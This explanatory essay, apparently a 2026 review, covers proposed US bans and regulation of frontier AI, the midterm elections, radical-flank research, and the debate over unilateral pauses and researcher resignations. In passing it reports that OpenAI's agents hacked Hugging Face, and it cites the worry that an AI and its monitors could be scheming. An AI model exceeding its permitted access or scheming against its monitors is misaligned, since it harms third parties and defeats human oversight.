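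Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators said in mid-September that none of the main AI bills was moving. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators have also proposed a ban.

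### Regulation as the likelier result

By December most attention in Washington had moved to three bills that would regulate frontier AI without banning it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
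|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Permanent ban, plus a pause until rules exist | Federal safety standards | Licence before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal standards |
| Who checks models | A new cabinet-level department | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Limits on the pace of development | Complete halt at first | Regulator may cap the growth of capabilities | None specified | None specified |
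| Leading sponsors | Sanders and Casar | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the pause campaigns want. Its regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

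The SAFE AI Act differs from the Sanders bill partly in where it places the burden of proof. The Sanders bill stops development until the government has rules that allow it to resume, while the SAFE AI Act lets development continue unless the government finds a reason to intervene. If regulators are slow or short of staff, the Sanders bill delays useful products and the SAFE AI Act lets dangerous ones through.

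Campaigners for a ban might see the regulatory bills as a success or a trap. A regulator that can block models could later enforce a pause, but its approval would make the models it passes more respectable. Landmine campaigners had the same fear when governments approved self-destructing mines. For an abstainer, the SAFE AI Act seems worth that risk because it would give the government a new power to slow development. The revised FRONTIER Act would give models the same official approval but offers abstainers less, because it has no binding federal standards.

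### The November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress and improved the prospects for regulation. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected Congress to pass a bill with tough safety standards early in 2027. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, but admitted that nothing about Trump was certain.

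*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, including $27.9 million from the side that opposes strict regulation. That side's main network, Leading the Future, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. Most Republicans whom AI committees backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two groups that oppose the industry's political spending targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost.

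It is harder to say how much AI had to do with this. Gage warns that most of those 11 were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the general swing. The results for Public First, a network that backs candidates in both parties who support AI regulation, provide a rough check. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if party mattered much more than AI.

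In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests. But Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped to shape several important races.

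The results are weak evidence for abstention in particular. Much of the money for the campaign to regulate frontier developers came from one of them, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. A group that had refused to build AI could not have raised that money by selling AI. This is an advantage of building it, but it also means that the best-funded advocates of AI safety depend on a company that a ban would close down or transform.

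Voters chose a form of abstention in local ballots on data centres, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, according to Gage. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If so, local opposition could slow AI more than any open letter has. It would also be the kind of partial pause critics fear, because companies could build in other states or abroad, and the United States might lose some of the computing advantage that gives it time to be careful.

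### Whether radicals help moderates

A demand for a ban might still be useful if it makes strict regulation look reasonable, but it might also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and they have tested for both effects.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

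Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect. This counts against the usual defence of asking for a ban, because Sanders, ControlAI and MIRI combine a radical aim with conventional tactics. But negotiations in Congress may work differently from first impressions in a survey, because a legislator who fears a ban has a practical reason to accept something milder, whatever the public thinks of the campaigners.

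A study of real protests found a similar pattern. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and reported the results in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, so it cannot rule out that something else, such as following the news more closely, caused both changes. It also measured support for an organisation rather than changes in the law.

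Radical groups may lose support while helping moderate ones. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. The two sets of results are compatible if people can tell the factions apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments could, because they read separate descriptions of two groups. The public may find this harder with AI, where opponents often call PauseAI, MIRI and worried Anthropic employees all "doomers".

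Stop AI's tactics are the closest the movement has to a radical flank, but blocking a doorway is much milder than the violence in the experiments. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man once associated with the group. Stop AI said it had already broken with him and remained committed to non-violence. Even if a frightening incident made other campaigners seem moderate to the public, it could alienate people who work at AI companies. By September 2026 some of them had become the ban's most credible supporters, and they had more to lose from supporting it than any outside campaigner.

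## The 2026 dispute over stopping alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development, while they continued to work on it. In September, one researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. At the end of October, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that quitting, or stopping alone, would probably make a good outcome less likely. Most of his critics share his fears and, like him, would welcome a worldwide pause, but they disagree with him about what careful people should do until then.

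### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI more capable faster than people can understand or control it. The world might then need to gain time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

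*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the request as a way to make sure the option to slow down exists later. This is more accurate than ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They proposed no limit on training and no date, did not say what the tools would be, and promised nothing about their own conduct.

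Most employees risked little by signing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement may still have done some good. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A company that fears being the only one to stop now has public evidence that its rivals' senior scientists are worried too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

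Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the race was "deadly" but that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The later dispute was about whether any actor should be willing to stop alone.

### A researcher quits

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He resigned on 8 September, writing on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Antonin (2026) in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

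*为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese blog post, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Coxon said he had become frightened of the models his team was about to train, or at the latest of the generation after them. One person described a plan to decide not to take part, resign and probably tell everyone, but had no idea what to do after that.

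Antonin, a software engineer, sees the resignation as a question of an engineer's responsibility for what he builds. On that view, Coxon did not need to predict whether leaving would slow Anthropic down, just as George, the chemist in Williams's story, could refuse a weapons job without disputing the forecast about his rival. Coxon also makes a complaint about consent by using the word "our" in his message.

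Giving up the shares also made the warning easier to believe. Sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for a powerful product, but Coxon no longer had one to advertise. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, then confirmed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger kept his job, so an employee can be this candid without quitting, although he was replying to someone who had quit.

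### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is popular among people who worry about AI. He published *Against SURA* on 31 October. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his label for a position that he thinks has become the consensus in the online communities where people have discussed AI risk for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which attributes three beliefs to SURA's supporters:

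- A company that takes the danger seriously must stop, even if it expects others to keep racing.
- Its employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

Alexander adds that these people have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway. That fairly describes the interviewee whose fourth step was blank.

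Alexander's own first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He wants people to work for it but thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C is the fallback. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out its steps in a critical reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026):

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over companies that do not.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
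3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Mowshowitz tries to summarise the argument in terms Alexander would accept. He says Alexander expects many of the good outcomes to come from Plan C, which works only if the leading companies care about alignment. If careful companies stop now, others take the lead. If worried employees resign, their company may stay in front with fewer people who would insist on slowing down at the end. Stopping alone therefore makes Plan A more likely but Plan C much less likely to succeed.

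Alexander also denies that stopping alone improves the chance of Plan A. A global pause needs public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped. A company can help with all of these while it continues to develop AI. Anthropic, for example, has paid for political campaigns. A company that closed its laboratories would have less money to spend, and governments might be less interested in its advice.

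Alexander thinks SURA's supporters need some combination of four claims to justify it: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations raise awareness and help bring about a pause. His critics defend all four to different degrees, but one of them began by denying that racing and stopping permanently are the only options.

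### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He describes a frontier developer that announces it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The developer moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and starts training again if other developers do not pause in response.

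The company's own pause would be easier to begin than a joint one because managers could define it to fit their existing teams, without first agreeing with competitors on what counts as capabilities research. They could then revise the definition with other companies and governments as they joined. The company could also keep selling its current models to help pay for the pause.

Irving says that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause and that Alexander admits this deep in the post. The charge is awkward for Alexander because his earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, mocks a similar mistake. In it, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. But some people, such as Häggström, do hold the view Alexander's post attacks.

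A country could also pause conditionally. Lifland favours an American halt in which the United States would resume development if talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This unilateral pause includes a plan in case the race continues, so Alexander's main complaint about SURA does not apply to it.

### Two developers choose

A game with two developers, Careful and Keen, shows why the condition matters. Each can pause or continue. The invented scores below combine safety with the advantages of leading, and higher scores are better.

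| | Keen pauses | Keen continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful pauses | Careful 6, Keen 6 | Careful 1, Keen 8 |
| Careful continues | Careful 5, Keen 1 | Careful 3, Keen 3 |

Both would rather pause together than race. But whatever Careful does, Keen does better by continuing. It scores 8 instead of 6 if Careful pauses, and 3 instead of 1 if Careful continues. If Careful pauses for good, Keen takes the lead and Careful's score falls from 3 to 1. In this case Alexander is right that stopping alone makes things worse.

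Now suppose Careful pauses for three months and promises to restart if Keen has not stopped by then. If Keen carries on, the race resumes with Careful slightly behind, so Careful scores 2.5 and Keen scores 3.5. Keen can no longer get 8, because Careful will not stay stopped. Keen would get 6 by pausing, so it pauses.

This works only if Keen can see that the pause is real and believes that Careful would restart. Keen must also want a joint pause. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it might score a joint pause at 2 and race on. Careful may not know which kind of rival it faces. Let f be the chance that Keen follows, and L the amount Careful loses if Keen does not. Careful gains 3 points if Keen follows, so pausing is worthwhile if

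3 × f > L × (1 − f)

| Careful's plan | Loss if Keen does not follow | Chance of following that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped for good | 2 | More than 40% |
| Restart after using up most of its lead | 1.5 | More than 33% |
| Restart after three months | 0.5 | More than 14% |

A short conditional pause can therefore be a good bet even if the rival will probably ignore it. It becomes a worse bet as the number of rivals grows. If Careful had four competitors that all had to stop, and each had an independent 60% chance of stopping, the chance that all four would stop would be only 13%.

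The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about the real value of f, and nobody has yet tried the experiment Irving proposes. No competitor is known to have joined OpenAI's 11-day halt in September, but OpenAI stopped to repair its own controls and did not offer to stay stopped if others joined. Anthropic also made no such offer when it delayed training for six weeks.

Irving also disagrees with Alexander about which kind of pause is easier to arrange. He thinks it is easier to persuade a company to stop first than to persuade it to promise to stop if its rivals do. The promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would react, which companies tend not to do. This is a good point, but his own plan has a similar weakness. After the three months, Careful has to decide whether a rival that has cancelled one training run but kept another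 has really followed. If Careful is losing customers, it will be tempted to decide that the rival has not. It could reduce that temptation by publishing its test for whether a rival has followed in advance and letting an outside body apply it.

### Duty and the effect of resigning

Mowshowitz begins from duty, writing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop and needs a very good reason to carry on. He does not consider himself a deontologist, someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but he says that building such a thing looks wrong by that standard. He also accepts that ethical people can disagree with him. His argument mainly shifts the burden of proof, so that employees must justify staying even if nobody has shown that quitting will help.

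Alexander can answer that he has given such a reason, because staying preserves Plan C. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that people should prepare for the alternative, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable versions of SURA probably help both plans. A resignation that alarms the public, for instance, might persuade legislators to act and also make the remaining managers more careful. Even if the world should prepare for both plans, each person does not have to, since some people can campaign for a pause while others work on alignment.

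Mowshowitz says it is obvious that quitting a major laboratory and raising the alarm works. Coxon's case is good evidence for this. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views five days after he resigned, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when Leike left OpenAI. Lawmakers called for regulation. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after the resignation he published his first essay on pacing. He may already have been preparing the essay, and he gave other reasons for it. Coxon had wanted Anthropic to stop racing, but Amodei responded with a plan to continue under stricter conditions.

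One success does not show that resignations usually work. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) points out that people had given similar warnings for years without much notice outside their own community. Coxon spoke after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and a run of startling results in mathematics, when far more people were ready to listen. The next researcher to resign may get less attention because the public has already heard the warning. Lambert also regrets that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that spread.

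The case for quitting also depends on the employee's job, and is much stronger for capabilities researchers, especially those prepared to speak in public. Coxon worked on capabilities, so by leaving he withheld labour from the race without weakening Anthropic's safety team. An alignment researcher who leaves gives up work that nearly everyone in this dispute wants done, and the company may lose a critic from its meetings. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both should quit. Some alignment researchers can continue their work elsewhere. 不懂经 reports that former employees have set up independent auditing organisations such as AVERI.

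### Is Plan C any different from racing?

Buterin compares Alexander's post with a message from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to dominate AI. The two men sound very different, but Buterin thinks their plans are effectively the same. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that their own side is good, and that their side should therefore build it first.

Buterin's moral objection uses an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander called logical argument an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Buterin says Plan C is the opposite of this ideal. Any company can believe that it is careful and its rivals are not, and a Chinese company could adopt the plan as sincerely as an American one. OpenAI's 2018 promise to give way to a careful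 rival had the same weakness.

Plan C differs from a bid for dominance in its later steps, when the careful companies are supposed to stop and spend their lead on safety. Until then the two plans look alike to rivals, who have to respond to what they can see, a company building powerful AI as fast as possible. So Buterin overstates the similarity of the aims but is right about the effect on rivals. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects mistrust among the safety-minded companies. He would rather spread defensive technology widely, split up model weights and give more people access to open models. That would reduce the danger that a few people control everything, but it would also make dangerous capabilities available to more people.

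In his answer, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes at length, Alexander says that he too favours fair bargains. His first choice is a pause that includes everyone, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. But he denies that when bargaining fails, the better side should surrender. He offers four comparisons:

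- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He wants all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but no country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter and wishes that nobody used it, but stays because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

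In each of these cases, the better side's success is at least tolerable. A Ukrainian victory would not put everyone on Earth at risk, but the careful company's AI might. Taking part in AI development also brings the danger closer, whereas voting for a Democrat does not bring the election forward. The nuclear comparison is the closest, and Glover used a similar one to show how unilateral disarmament could end in disaster. But a country can keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent without ever firing them, while a company that builds superintelligence under Plan C intends to release it.

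Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, offers four comparisons of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels prepare to overthrow the government, and a second militia prepares to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, in order to seize power before another country does. A third compares joining an AI company to joining a lethally addictive social network whose founders promise to make it safe once everyone has signed up. In the last, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are better people than its competitor's, and an employee wonders whether to quit.

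Pace's examples include what Alexander's leave out, that the better side's project is itself dangerous. But the militia and nuclear examples assume that somebody has already stopped the worse side, while Alexander's argument is about what to do when nobody has. Those two examples are more useful as advice to governments, which can restrain both sides, than to an employee, who can restrain only one. The doomsday company is closer to Coxon's situation, but calling its product a doomsday device assumes that careful builders cannot make it safe, which is part of the dispute.

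### Decker's support for Alexander

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side on 2 November. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, which opens with an advertisement for jobs there. Decker says his views are entirely independent of the sponsorship. His arguments need an answer either way, but the sponsorship is relevant because Mechanize is hiring engineers and Decker says decent people can work for AI companies.

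Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, first argues that a pause now would come too early. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because an AI would need far more robots to keep its machines running afterward. He thinks the real threats are people using AI to make biological weapons, or hacking that convinces great powers they are under attack, and he considers both unlikely. Safety precautions take money and time, so he argues that companies need a lead to fund and carry them out, and should not waste that lead while models are fairly safe. He recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse that now look silly.

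Waiting to pause could make sense if he is right about the three years, but governments would probably need much of that time to negotiate a treaty and build ways to verify compliance. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so the period when a pause is useful may come sooner than past progress suggests. As the GPT-2 example shows, a false alarm can look foolish but do little harm to the company that raises it, since OpenAI released the full model within the year and went on to lead the field.

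Decker's second point is that companies will listen to critics only if they believe the critics want AI to succeed. If campaigners say that no decent person would work for an AI company, executives will treat every warning as a ploy to shut the company down. This is a drawback of the moral case for quitting, though it applies less to Coxon, who had built models for three years and still called Anthropic's safety work sincere.

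Finally, Decker argues that a pause lasting until alignment is solved would never end, because nobody could ever know that it was solved. An AI could always be scheming, and so could any AI that monitors it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that fear misplaced. She writes that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as they say. Decker's closing example also weakens his argument. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, he notes that we can never prove we have understood a foreign word, yet we communicate well enough. A pause could likewise end when the evidence for safety was good enough, as the halt on recombinant DNA did.

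### Facts and values

How likely rivals are to follow and how much of a lead there will be to use are both questions of fact. Amodei put the American lead over China at six to 12 months, but CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month it can use when it matters. CA23 believes that Anthropic is already following something like Plan C, and grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

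The estimates differ partly because they measure different leads. If all the leading American companies count as careful and cooperate, they might have a lead of six months or more over China. If only Anthropic counts, the lead may be a few weeks. Plan A is so hard to achieve because it needs competitors to agree, and Plan C's final steps need the same kind of agreement, though among fewer competitors. Alexander's reasons for doubting that Plan A will happen are therefore also reasons to doubt Plan C.

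The difficulty of alignment affects how much anyone should sacrifice to protect Plan C. Suppose that a global pause has a 15% chance of happening and would turn out well 90% of the time, and that Plan C would otherwise work half the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

15% × 90% + 85% × 50% = 56%

Suppose also that stopping alone raises the chance of a global pause to 20%. Stopping would still do harm overall if it cut Plan C's success rate from 50% to less than 47.5%. But if alignment is so hard that Plan C would work only 10% of the time, stopping could halve that rate before it did harm overall. Two people who agree about how rivals would react can therefore still disagree about stopping alone, because one of them thinks Plan C is unlikely to work anyway.

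Evidence and argument can narrow disagreements like these. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted to make more changes. They report that they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer in their views.

The moral disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that Anthropic's presence in the race lowers the risk of extinction from, say, 20% to 17%. Someone who judges only by outcomes would see that as a strong reason for Anthropic's staff to stay. Someone who accepts the argument from duty could still ask what entitles the staff to help impose a 17% risk on people who never agreed to it. Buterin could still ask whether the staff would accept the same reasoning from a rival. Even an employee who sees nothing wrong in principle with building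 AI might have to quit if it became clear that the company would never use its lead for safety.
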